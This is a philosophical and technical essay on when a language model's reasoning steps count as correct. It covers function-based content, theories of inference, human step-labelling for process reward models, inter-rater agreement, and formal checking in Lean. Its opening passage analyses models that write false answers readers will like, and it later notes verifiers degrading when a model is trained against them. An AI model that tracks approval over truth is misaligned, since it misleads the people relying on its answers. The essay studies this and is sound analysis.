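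The reply works for some states and not for others. A frog cannot directly detect whether a snap of the tongue will lead to offspring, but a network can detect many things annotators like, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. If training kept a state because it responded to those features, the state's function concerns approval. One model may contain states of both kinds. When it writes a false answer that its reader will like, the state that tracks the value of the fraction may be accurate, with another state overriding it. Or the network may have no such state and track only what the reader will accept. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at situations in which the true answer is not the one people approve of.

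If correctness and rater approval never diverged in training, we can't tell from the history of rewards which of them a model's internal state tracks. This is the rule-following problem again, because a finite history of selection fits more than one function. Looking at how the state works may help us tell. A mechanism that computes the remainder after a division has no access to anybody's opinions, so it would be strange to say that it tracks them. It's hard to name a comparable way for a network to compute whether a summary is fair without modelling what readers think, so the view that the state tracks approval is much harder to reject in that case.

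There may also be no annotators, as in Olmo 3's preference tuning, which favoured a larger model's responses. By the same argument, a third candidate for the function is then to track what the larger model would write.

### Selection by programmed checks

When a program assigns the reward, a model's internal states may have the function of passing the program's check rather than tracking the truth. The two can differ because the stored answer may be wrong, or the program may reject 2/4 because it accepts only the characters 1/2. Code may also pass every test and still fail on an untested input. But a program that compares two numbers ignores tone, so it doesn't reward states that track a pleasing manner. In arithmetic, where answer keys are mostly right, tracking the true value is also an efficient way to pass. States that help produce the final answer therefore more plausibly have the function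 of tracking truth when the reward comes from a programmed check than when it comes from human preference.

A check on the final answer favors valid written steps only to the extent that they lead to more right answers across the training problems. It rewards striking out the sixes in 16/64 as much as dividing the top and bottom by 16, since both give 1/4. Annotators who read the steps line by line can miss errors and be swayed by good prose, but they at least reward something about the steps themselves.

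### Taking premises to support a conclusion

A network might have states that represent numbers correctly and still not reason with them, since reasoning depends on how one state leads to another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be inference, the first two judgements must do more than cause the third. A habitually depressed man's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

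Boghossian's answer is the taking condition, on which a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. He thinks only a condition of this kind respects the fact that reasoning is "something we do, not just something that happens to us". He also uses it to explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but no ordinary person could take it to follow without seeing the proof.

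It is hard to say what taking is. Suppose a pupil knows that 16 divides both 16 and 64, and that dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number doesn't change its value. She concludes that 16/64 = 1/4. If taking is a further belief that these two premises imply the conclusion, and she reasons from it as a third premise, she needs another belief that all three imply the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Boghossian adds that a child playing hide-and-seek can reason about where his friend is hiding without any beliefs about premises and conclusions.

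Boghossian prefers to say that a thinker infers by following a rule, but this also leads to a regress. He compares a rule of inference with a personal policy of answering every email immediately. To follow the policy, someone has to grasp what it requires, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that she must answer it. That is itself an inference, so if every inference requires following a rule, she can never start. This problem is separate from Kripke's, because it arises even if there is a definite fact about which rule she has adopted. Boghossian ends by accepting that nobody can analyse rule-following in more basic terms.

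If Boghossian is right, it's hard to see how anyone could find out whether a model infers. He allows that a mechanism below the level of the person, which encodes a rule and automatically produces the conclusion, may describe quick, automatic thinking, but not the reasoning he is interested in. A circuit in a network looks like a mechanism of this kind, so finding one wouldn't settle whether the model infers. The word "therefore" in a chain of thought wouldn't settle it either, since a model could write it out of habit.

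In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) reject the taking condition even for people. They distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion, which requires representing the support, from merely treating them as if they did. On their view, someone who infers is committed to the support in the sense that her inference is defensible only if the support exists, but she need not have any thought about it.

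A supporter of the taking condition can say that the pupil who cancels the sixes errs by taking the step to be legitimate. McHugh and Way think a simpler explanation of bad inferences is at least as good. Inference is an attempt to get from truths to further truths, so preserving truth is a norm of inference itself, and an invalid inference violates that norm even when its conclusion happens to be true. On this explanation, whether the step is correct doesn't depend on what the reasoner thinks of it. However, McHugh and Way are discussing something a person does, and they don't extend their claim to the information processing below that level.

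Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition rules out too much and fails to separate inference from association. A toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" seems to know who has arrived. It isn't clear how she could know this except by inference, but she presumably has no concept of one thing supporting another. The depressed man, in turn, might mistakenly take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this whole state of mind might then set off the conclusion by mere association. He would meet the condition without having inferred anything. Smithies offers no analysis of inference in its place and doubts that there is one.

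### Rules that work whatever the content

Other philosophers start from the difference between inference and association. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a bare inferential transition as a move between two states with sentence-like structure, where a rule built into the system leads from states with the first structure to states with the second, and nothing else intervenes to produce the move. A rule is built in if the system would make the move whenever the first structure occurred, barring interference from outside or from a lower level, such as a blow to the head. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress never begins.

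They cite experiments which suggest that people make such moves without noticing. In one, subjects saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds and then p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to see it consciously. This made them readier to process q. Showing q instead did not make them readier to process p, although the sentence had mentioned both. A built-in rule for inferring q from p would predict this difference, but association alone would not.

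The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a broader distinction, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models. Some computations depend on the particular contents they connect, such as a learned tendency to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others apply the same procedure whatever the contents are, such as inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Shea's distinction does not require a sentence-like format, so it can apply to neural networks even though it is still unclear whether their vectors have parts the way sentences do.

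Neither distinction separates right steps from wrong ones. A model that has memorised 16/64 = 1/4 makes a content-specific move and is right. A model that strikes out any digit shared by the top and the bottom applies a general procedure, but it wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. Its steps might even be bare inferential transitions, if its states have the right structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a misinference as a performance error, in which something stops the system from following its own rule. The digit-striking model is following its rule, so its mistake is not a misinference in their sense. They leave open whether the logic built into human minds is a good one, and they say that their account does not address norms. So their account may let us identify which rule a system is using, but we need another standard to judge whether that rule is correct.

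### Commitments

On Robert Brandom's view, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and other people can ask whether she is entitled to it. If she claims that 12/24 = 1/4, she is also committed to 12 × 4 = 24 × 1, or 48 = 24. Others can point this out, and she then has to withdraw the claim or lose her standing with them. For Brandom, reasoning means working through such commitments and taking responsibility for them.

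In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) uses this view to argue that language models only conform to the norms of reasoning. A chatbot can give reasons, respond to a challenge and take back what it wrote, but according to Sambrotta, nobody is committing to anything when it does. Children learn a language from people who treat them as answerable for what they say, whereas he argues that developers calibrate a model to reproduce statistical regularities, and that feedback from raters doesn't change this. He calls the model's outputs simulations of assertion.

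His description of training fits pretraining better than the later stages, where a program can reward a model for giving the right value of a fraction. That reward applies a standard of arithmetic rather than one based on which words tend to occur together. But his main point doesn't depend on this, because rewarding a system is different from holding it responsible. A more accurate model would be no more responsible than a less accurate one. It would become responsible only through a change in its social position, as Fenoglio also argues.

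Even so, a step may not need such a change to be correct. Arai and Tsugawa start from the same philosopher and conclude that human feedback already sets norms for models' sentences. Conforming to a norm may be enough to make a step correct. A line of working that conforms to the norms of division is correct by those norms, even if its author owes nobody an explanation.

### Text without an author

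On one view, a chain of thought can be assessed logically as long as its sentences mean something, whatever produced them. If a printer's error turns 16/64 = 1/4 into 16/64 = 1/2, the printed line is false even though nobody asserted it. The definition of validity refers to premises and a conclusion but not to an author, and Frege would have seen no reason to add one.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a language model's text has no meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. Many expressions can mean several things, and on this view the speaker's intentions determine which is meant. If the argument succeeds, nothing in a model's text can be valid or invalid.

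Millière and Buckner survey several replies. Most start from Kripke and Hilary Putnam's idea that a name refers to something through a chain of uses that leads back to its introduction, so people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. A model's words may have inherited their reference from human text in the same way. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as others had, which models may be unable to do, but some philosophers argue that a model's design serves the same purpose as this intention, or that no intention is necessary. New names are harder to explain because they have no earlier use from which to inherit a reference. Mathematical working contains many new names, but most are defined in words that already have a meaning, as in "let k be the largest common factor".

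Readers can also choose an interpretation and assess the text under it, which is enough for most purposes. Striking out the sixes is an invalid step if read as arithmetic, but correct if read as an instruction to delete a character that two strings share. This kind of correctness depends on the readers' language, which makes the line a claim about fractions, but readers don't decide whether that claim is true.

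### What each account would have to find

The accounts put the evidence in different places, and some of them supply only part of a standard.

| Account | What a model would need | When something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Function-based content | A state that carries information, affects the output and survived training for that reason | The state misrepresents what it has the function to track |
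| Taking condition | The model itself takes its premises to support the conclusion, and concludes because of this | The premises do not support the conclusion |
| Bare inferential transitions | Sentence-like states and a built-in rule that connects them | Interference breaks the rule; a bad rule needs a separate standard |
| Shea's general computations | One procedure that runs the same way on different contents | The procedure needs a separate standard |
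| Brandom's commitments | A position in which others can hold the model to what it writes | The model is not entitled to its commitment |
| Validity of the text | Nothing inside the model, only sentences with a meaning | The conclusion can be false while the premises are true |

Three models could all write 1/4 for 16/64 but get there in different ways. One remembers the answer, one strikes out the shared 6, and one divides by the common factor. All three could contain states with the function of representing numbers, but only the second and third apply a general procedure, and only the third uses one that preserves the value of every fraction. Researchers could in principle discover all this by studying the networks and their training. They could not find out this way whether any of the three meets Boghossian's condition, and they would have to study the people and institutions around the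 model to find out whether it meets Brandom's. Millière and Buckner accordingly judge the case for reasoning in language models to be tenuous on the more demanding accounts, but on the functional accounts they find increasingly suggestive evidence that such models can reason at least in principle.

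## Human judgements of reasoning steps

Someone who knows the subject can check a written chain of thought by reading it, without a theory of how the model works internally. Developers have used many such judgements as training data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps that a model had written, and trained another model to predict them. This second model, called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution as well as its final answer. The models came from the GPT-4 generation and are long out of date, but the paper describes the labelling in enough detail to show what a human judgement of a step involves.

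### How people label steps

Labelling reasoning steps requires deciding where each step begins and ends. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions to start each step on a new line, so a step was whatever the model put on one line. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one method.

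The instructions defined three labels. A step was neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. It was positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. A labeller following these instructions would therefore mark a correct step negative if it contained a calculation that was hard to verify, and would not mark a true statement positive if it made no progress towards the solution, so "positive" did not mean "valid". Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe neutral as the label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones, and on that description too "positive" means something other than "valid".

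The labels also came from people whom the researchers had selected partly for agreeing with them. The researchers first marked which steps in certain solutions it was reasonable to call incorrect. They then admitted only labellers who agreed with them on at least 75 per cent of 30 such test questions. Later they slipped more of these questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

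The process reward model reads a problem and the solution so far. At the end of each step, it gives a probability that the step is acceptable. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60. If the probability of one step drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.06.

To test the model, the researchers generated many solutions to each of 500 new problems and picked the one the model scored highest. That solution's final answer was right 78.2 per cent of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same method reached 72.9 per cent. A reward model trained only on whole solutions marked right or wrong reached 63.8 per cent, though it learned from a different set of solutions. The labellers' opinions had no influence on which answers to the new problems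 were correct, so the results are evidence that the labels carried information about mathematics and not just about the labellers' taste. But the results do not measure how often the labels were right, since bad working can lead to a right answer.

According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels for such models now come mostly from human annotators or from sampling attempts to finish the solution from each step and checking whether they succeed.

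### Rules for contested cases

Labellers can disagree about a step without disagreeing about any of the mathematics. Suppose a model has to find 12/24 of 60 and writes four steps:

1. Strike out the 2s, so 12/24 = 1/4.
2. A quarter of 60 is 15.
3. But 12 is half of 24, so 12/24 is really 1/2.
4. Half of 60 is 30.

Projects have different rules for labelling the steps that follow an error. For most of their data, Lightman and colleagues ended the task at the first negative step. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had experts label model-written solutions to olympiad problems under the rule that any step derived from an incorrect step is itself incorrect. In their example, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The second step counts as incorrect,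 even though 3 + 5 is 8, because it uses the incorrect 3.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, built a verifier, a language model that looks for the first error in a solution. Their instructions for it are more lenient. If a later revision is accurate and reasonable, the step it corrects counts as correct. Applied to the four steps above, the rules give these labels:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
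|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Negative | No label | No label | No label |
| *AutoPRM* | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Pandit and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Wu and colleagues (verifier) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Annotators who apply these rules can all accept that a quarter of 60 is 15 and that 12/24 is 1/2. Pandit and colleagues ask whether each step could stand in a complete proof, as a competition judge would, while Wu and colleagues ask whether the solution ends up sound. Logic does not determine which question to ask about a mistake that the writer has taken back, so the people who write the guidelines have to choose.

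The rater view is right that people stipulate what counts as a correct step, but this only sets the condition a step must meet. Under the rule in *Hard2Verify*, step 1 is incorrect because 12/24 is not 1/4, and a labeller who accepted it would be misapplying the rule.

Guidelines also differ over how large a gap a proof may contain. Wu and colleagues told their human annotators to tolerate a flawed step if two or three sentences would repair it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes expert graders who counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some answers were borderline by that standard. Pandit and colleagues were stricter and required their annotators to confirm that a theorem's conditions held whenever a step relied on it.

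The human annotators for *OPV* rarely had to judge retracted mistakes, because a language model first rewrote each chain of thought as a short solution, leaving out failed attempts and abandoned assumptions. This makes labelling much quicker, but the annotators then judge the rewritten text rather than the original reasoning. The rewriting can also introduce errors. When experts checked 50 solutions that the verifier had flagged, they found two whose only fault was a gap that the summary had created.

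### Agreement beyond chance

When two people label the same steps, they may agree often simply because both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of steps on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their own observed proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

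Suppose two raters each accept 90 per cent of the steps and agree on 87 per cent. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the steps and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28.

It is so low because the two raters mostly reject different steps. Out of 1,000 steps, both accept 835, both reject 35, and they disagree about the other 130. Each rater rejects 100 steps, but the other rejects only 35 of those. Since labelling is largely meant to find errors, the 87 per cent agreement makes these raters look far more reliable than they are.

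Kappa depends on how common each label is, so comparing kappas from datasets with very different error rates is risky. If the same two raters each accepted half of the steps and still agreed on 87 per cent, kappa would be 0.74.

A low kappa may also reflect a vague instruction. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by searching through documents, compares a frontier model's labels with those of the model that labelled the training data. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. But the criterion for a reasoning step was whether it provided "new useful information", which the paper calls subjective. Two labellers could agree completely about whether a step follows from earlier ones and still disagree about whether it is useful.

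Kappa compares raters only with each other, so a high kappa does not show that they are right, either. Suppose two raters judge the five earlier cancellations, from 16/64 to 12/24, by checking only whether the new fraction has the right value. They both accept the first four and reject the last, so kappa is 1. Yet all five cancellations apply the same invalid rule, so the raters have approved four invalid steps.

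Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) found in *IMProofBench* that different models sometimes independently took the same unjustified shortcut, and warn that the similar arguments can give a user a false sense of consensus.

### How far mathematicians agree about proofs

*IMProofBench* contains 77 research-level problems that ask for a proof. The mathematician who wrote a problem grades each model's answer from 0 to 3 and also marks features such as a correct end result or faulty logic. To test the grading, Schmitt and colleagues had several people independently grade answers to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. The graders agreed 93.7 per cent of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7 per cent on whether the logic was faulty.

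The graders gave the same overall grade in 56.2 per cent of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because two people choosing among four grades at random would come within one point 62.5 per cent of the time. The graders' 66.7 per cent agreement on whether the logic was faulty is also hard to interpret without knowing how often they reported faults. If each did so for 30 per cent of the answers, chance agreement would be 58 per cent and kappa only about 0.2.

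Some of the disagreement arose when a model cited a published result and the second grader, who was less expert in the area than the problem's author, marked the solution as incorrect because they did not know that the result existed and applied. In these cases one grader was wrong about something a literature search could settle, so it would be odd to describe the two as having different standards.

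Some disagreements about whether a proof is valid persist even after people see the objection to it. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most kept their verdict. So most had probably not just overlooked the problem. They may have thought that it was not a problem, or that a proof at this level could leave the point out. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share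 a single standard of validity.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement on some kinds of argument. They gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and asked which of them were proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, report the percentages:

| Argument | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two typical textbook proofs | Over 98% agreement, accepted |
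| An argument from empirical evidence alone | Over 98% agreement, rejected |
| A computer-assisted proof | 62% accepted |
| A purely visual proof | 39% accepted |

The mathematicians saw the visual and computer-assisted arguments as atypical and knew many colleagues might judge them differently. The calculus study used one argument and this study used five, so we can't estimate how often mathematicians would disagree about an ordinary step. But together the two studies make it implausible that mathematicians agree about everything or that their verdicts are arbitrary.

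In these studies, "valid" also means more than it does in logic. A mathematician can believe a theorem, and think a diagram is a good reason to believe it, but still refuse to call the diagram a proof. In related work that Davies and colleagues describe, Czocher and Weber define proof by a cluster of properties: it is convincing, perspicuous, a priori, transparent and sanctioned by the mathematical community. An argument can lack some of these and still be a proof. On this definition, agreement is part of what makes something a proof. This supports the rater view, but it does not show that agreement is part of what makes a conclusion follow from its premises.

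Davies and colleagues also tested whether mathematicians share an idea of proof. They collected 175 short explanations of what mathematicians mean by "proof" and had 29 mathematicians choose the better explanation from each of a series of pairs. When the researchers split these judges randomly into two groups, the groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.68. For ten judges who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16, the correlation was 0.39. The mathematicians evidently responded to something in the content that the others missed. This gives some independent support to the idea of a suitable rater, although it is easier to agree about a description of proof than about a proof.

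### Models as graders

Grading difficult proofs takes people a long time. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They labelled 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators accepted 58 per cent of the steps.

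The researchers then asked 29 models to do the same job. The table shows the results for four of them and for an imaginary grader that accepts every step. Overall agreement and kappa are calculated from the reported rates and the number of steps that people accepted.

| Grader | Accepted, of steps people accepted | Rejected, of steps people rejected | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
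| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 81% | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 61% | 0.10 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 58% | 0 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern is still informative, because the models accepted good steps at nearly the same rate but varied enormously in how many bad ones they caught. Llama-3.3-70B accepted nearly every step and still agreed with people on 61 per cent of them.

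In one case, a solution claimed that two polynomials were identical but showed only that they were equal at a single point. The model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, and the human annotators rejected it. The annotators were right because different polynomials can be equal at one point. Anyone can check this with x² and 2x − 1, which are equal when x is 1 but not when x is 2. This mathematical reason justifies the annotators' label, regardless of whether a person or a model gave it. The annotators also weren't working entirely apart from machines, since they could use Python, mathematical software and language models as aids.

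### What a verifier can guarantee

If a developer trains a verifier on an expert's labels and shows that it will rarely disagree with the expert on new solutions of the same kind, that guarantee is useful, but it covers agreement with the expert rather than the correctness of the solutions. Even a small rate of disagreement can cause problems.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to hard problems and the expert would accept only 10 of them. A verifier that accepts those 10 and 20 bad ones agrees with the expert 98 per cent of the time, but two-thirds of the solutions it accepts are bad. A developer who trains the next model on the accepted solutions will mostly be training it on mistakes. To prevent this, the guarantee has to limit false acceptances separately. A verifier that accepted every good solution and at most one in a thousand bad ones would accept at most about 11 solutions, 10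 of them good.

The guarantee also stops applying when the solutions change, as they do when a model is trained against the verifier. Lightman and colleagues dealt with a version of this problem by asking people to label solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that had the wrong final answer, which meant the model had misjudged at least one step in each. Pandit and colleagues give an example of how much the kind of solution matters. A process reward model called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. It had been trained on automatic labels, but human labels alone would not ensure that a verifier stayed accurate on harder problems and subtler errors.

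The choice of labels further limits what agreement with experts can guarantee. For *OPV*, three experts examined each solution independently, and Wu and colleagues kept the solution only if all three found it correct or at least two placed an error within two steps of each other. This removes many careless labels, but it also removes the cases on which experts disagree, so a good score on the remaining ones is little evidence of how the verifier will handle disputed steps. And if the experts share a mistake, a verifier that matches them perfectly will repeat it. Detecting a shared mistake requires checking the experts' verdicts against something other than more of their own.

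### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, with final answers that a program can check. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. These problems had already passed expert review, so the number of errors should lower confidence in expert agreement as evidence. The errors are also a problem for the rater view, which holds that "correct" means what suitable raters accept. Suitable raters had accepted these problems and answers, so it is hard to say on that view what was wrong with them.

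Suppose a benchmark's answer key says that 12/24 simplifies to 1/4, and reviewers later change the answer to 1/2. Almost everyone would say that a model that answered 1/2 before the change was correct all along, even though the old key marked it wrong. On the simplest rater view, its answer was incorrect at the time and became correct when the reviewers changed their minds. Corrections to ambiguous questions are a weaker test of that view, because a question with two readings may have no single correct answer until someone chooses a reading. In that case the correction is a stipulation, like the rules for retracted steps.

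A defender of the rater view can reply that a correction is only agreement among better-informed raters. Reviewers rework the problem, run programs and discuss the results, then replace one set of verdicts with another. They never compare the answer key with arithmetic itself. On this version of the view, "correct" means what raters would accept after enough investigation, and the old key was wrong because raters would have rejected it after that investigation.

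This view is better than the simple one because it allows everybody to be wrong at a given moment and accurately describes how people find errors. But "better-informed" has the same problem as "suitable". Either the account is circular, or better-informed raters can still share a mistake. Reviewers check corrections as well because they know such shared mistakes are possible.

The defender could avoid both problems by appealing to the verdict raters would eventually settle on, however long that took. But the obvious explanation for why they would settle on 1/2 is that 12 × 2 = 24, so dividing the top and bottom of 12/24 by 12 gives 1/2. This explanation involves only numbers and a rule for fractions, not the raters. If the raters' eventual agreement made 1/2 correct, its correctness could not help explain why they agreed.

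Even if 12 × 2 = 24 counts as a reason only within the human practice of arithmetic, as the defender may argue, the standard is then what the reasons in that practice support, and any actual group of raters can fail to meet it. Accepting this standard means giving up the claim that agreement makes an answer correct. This holds whether arithmetic describes independent facts or follows from rules that people adopted, because on both accounts the old answer key was wrong before anyone noticed.

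The argument depends on a calculation that explains why informed people would come to agree. It is much less clear that any such explanation exists in ethics or philosophy, so the defender's reply is harder to dismiss there.

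## Formal proof checking

Reviewers who correct a benchmark's answer key rely on the same kind of judgement that allowed the error. A proof assistant replaces most of that judgement with computation. It is software for writing proofs in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning and every step must follow a fixed rule, so a program can check the whole proof. Most recent work on formal proof with language models uses a proof assistant called Lean.

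### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof has a statement and a proof term. For the running example, the statement is:

(16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4

Here ℚ stands for the rational numbers, which are the numbers that can be written as fractions of integers. The proof term is an expression that records how the statement follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.

Lean treats a proof of "if p then q" as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Suppose h proves that if it rained, the streets are wet, and r proves that it rained. Then "h r", which applies h to r, proves that the streets are wet. If s proves that it snowed, "h s" doesn't prove anything, because h only takes proofs that it rained. Even a million-line proof consists of applications like "h r" and a few other constructions.

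A small core program, the kernel, works out what a term proves and compares the result with the statement. People rarely write terms by hand and instead use tactics, which are programs that construct them. For example, a tactic called norm_num proves the statement about 16/64 in one line. A buggy tactic or a language model may produce an invalid proof, but the kernel will reject it as long as the kernel itself works, because it checks the finished term regardless of where it came from.

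Users still have to trust the kernel and the axioms. Lean's standard axioms are that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that a proof may pick an element from any collection that has one, and that a proof may group related objects together and treat them as equal. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two ways a file can avoid the full check. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof, so if someone leaves it in a minor lemma, Lean also accepts everything that depends on that lemma. A tactic called native_decide uses Lean's compiler for part of the checking, so users have to trust the compiler too. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

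Hardware can also be at fault, and Tanswell and Berg mention early Pentium processors, which got some divisions wrong. They also quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's advice that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Someone who doubts a result can run the check on another machine, or with a checker that other people wrote in another programming language. So a kernel's acceptance is evidence that a proof is correct, usually much stronger evidence than a good rater's approval. It doesn't make the proof correct, since a kernel with a bug could accept a proof that breaks the rules.

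### The cancelled sixes in Lean

Lean accepts a proof of 16/64 = 1/4 by ordinary arithmetic. This doesn't justify getting 1/4 by striking out the sixes, because neither the formal statement nor its proof involves digits. A model could write "strike out the sixes" in a comment above the proof, and Lean would ignore it.

To test the method, someone has to state it as a general rule:

for all digits a, b and c from 1 to 9, (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c

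Lean can prove that this rule is false with the counterexample a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, for which the rule gives 12/24 = 1/4 instead of 1/2. A formal check covers only what someone has formalised, so the same line of a chain of thought can pass if the translator writes down only its equation and fail if the translator writes down the rule behind it.

A bad translation may also pass without any warning. If the translator leaves out ℚ, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds down when dividing them. Then 16/64 = 1/4 is true only because both sides round down to 0. Lean will accept 12/24 = 1/4 for the same reason. The kernel has made no mistake, because this is a true theorem about rounded division, but it isn't the claim about fractions that the reader had in mind.

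### Models that write formal proofs

If a model writes its proof in Lean from the start, Lean's kernel can check it, and nobody has to judge its prose. The result of the kernel's check can also serve as a reward in training. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean. It took up to three days on some of them. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (December 2024) reported that models working in ordinary language had still mostly succeeded only at high-school mathematics.

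In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their best agent solved nine of them, or 2.5 per cent, without human help.

Models do far better on theorems that people have already proved. Lean's public leaderboard tests systems on hard theorems, most of which have a known proof in ordinary language, and checks their solutions automatically. The leading system had solved 45 in the June 2026 listing and 264 in the September listing. The organisers accept new problems, so part of the increase may come from a longer list.

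By autumn 2026, models were formalising whole areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages and that no person had fully understood. Axiom reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians had relied on these papers for years, so the formal check found mistakes that many qualified raters had missed.

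Formal proof also has uses outside mathematics. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests verifying that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a contract written as computer code caps someone's liability at a certain amount. These proofs depend on assumptions about how the policies and contracts will work in practice, and the kernel can't test those assumptions.

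### Translating ordinary reasoning

Most chains of thought are in ordinary language, so a program can check their logic only after they are translated into a formal language. Autoformalisation, the machine translation of mathematical language into a formal one, had low success rates at first. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues (2022) found that a model perfectly translated 25.3 per cent of a set of competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant.

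Models have improved a great deal since then, but not steadily. Quanta Magazine reports that a Meta paper from May 2026, which claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks, was full of errors. Independent experts were satisfied with the work of Anthropic and Axiom later that year. Short statements can also contain errors. The listing on Lean's package site for a version of miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems, mentions corrections to the formal statements. A model that proved an incorrect formal statement would have solved a different problem from the one the benchmark describes.

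Other tools apply the same idea to individual steps. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step of a chain of thought into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver program then tests whether the step follows from what came before by looking for a situation in which the premises are true and the step is false.

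Steps in ordinary language usually leave some premises unstated, so VeriCoT also looks for supporting premises in the source document or in common knowledge. Suppose a model strikes out the sixes and writes 16/64 = 1/4. If the translation contains only the equation, the solver can confirm it by arithmetic. If it includes the model's reason, the step needs the false premise that striking out a shared digit never changes a fraction's value. The solver can't reject this premise unless it contradicts something else the solver has been given, so a rater has to judge it. In VeriCoT, that rater can be a language model. Separating a step's logic from its assumptions makes a bad assumption easier to find, but VeriCoT still relies on a rater to judge many of the assumptions.

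Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical questions, and found that passing the check strongly predicted a correct final answer. This doesn't measure how many translations were faithful, because a mistranslated step can pass in a solution whose answer is right. Other tools choose among several candidate answers by translating the problem into Lean once, inserting each answer in turn and seeing which version Lean can prove. These tools don't check the working that led to each answer.

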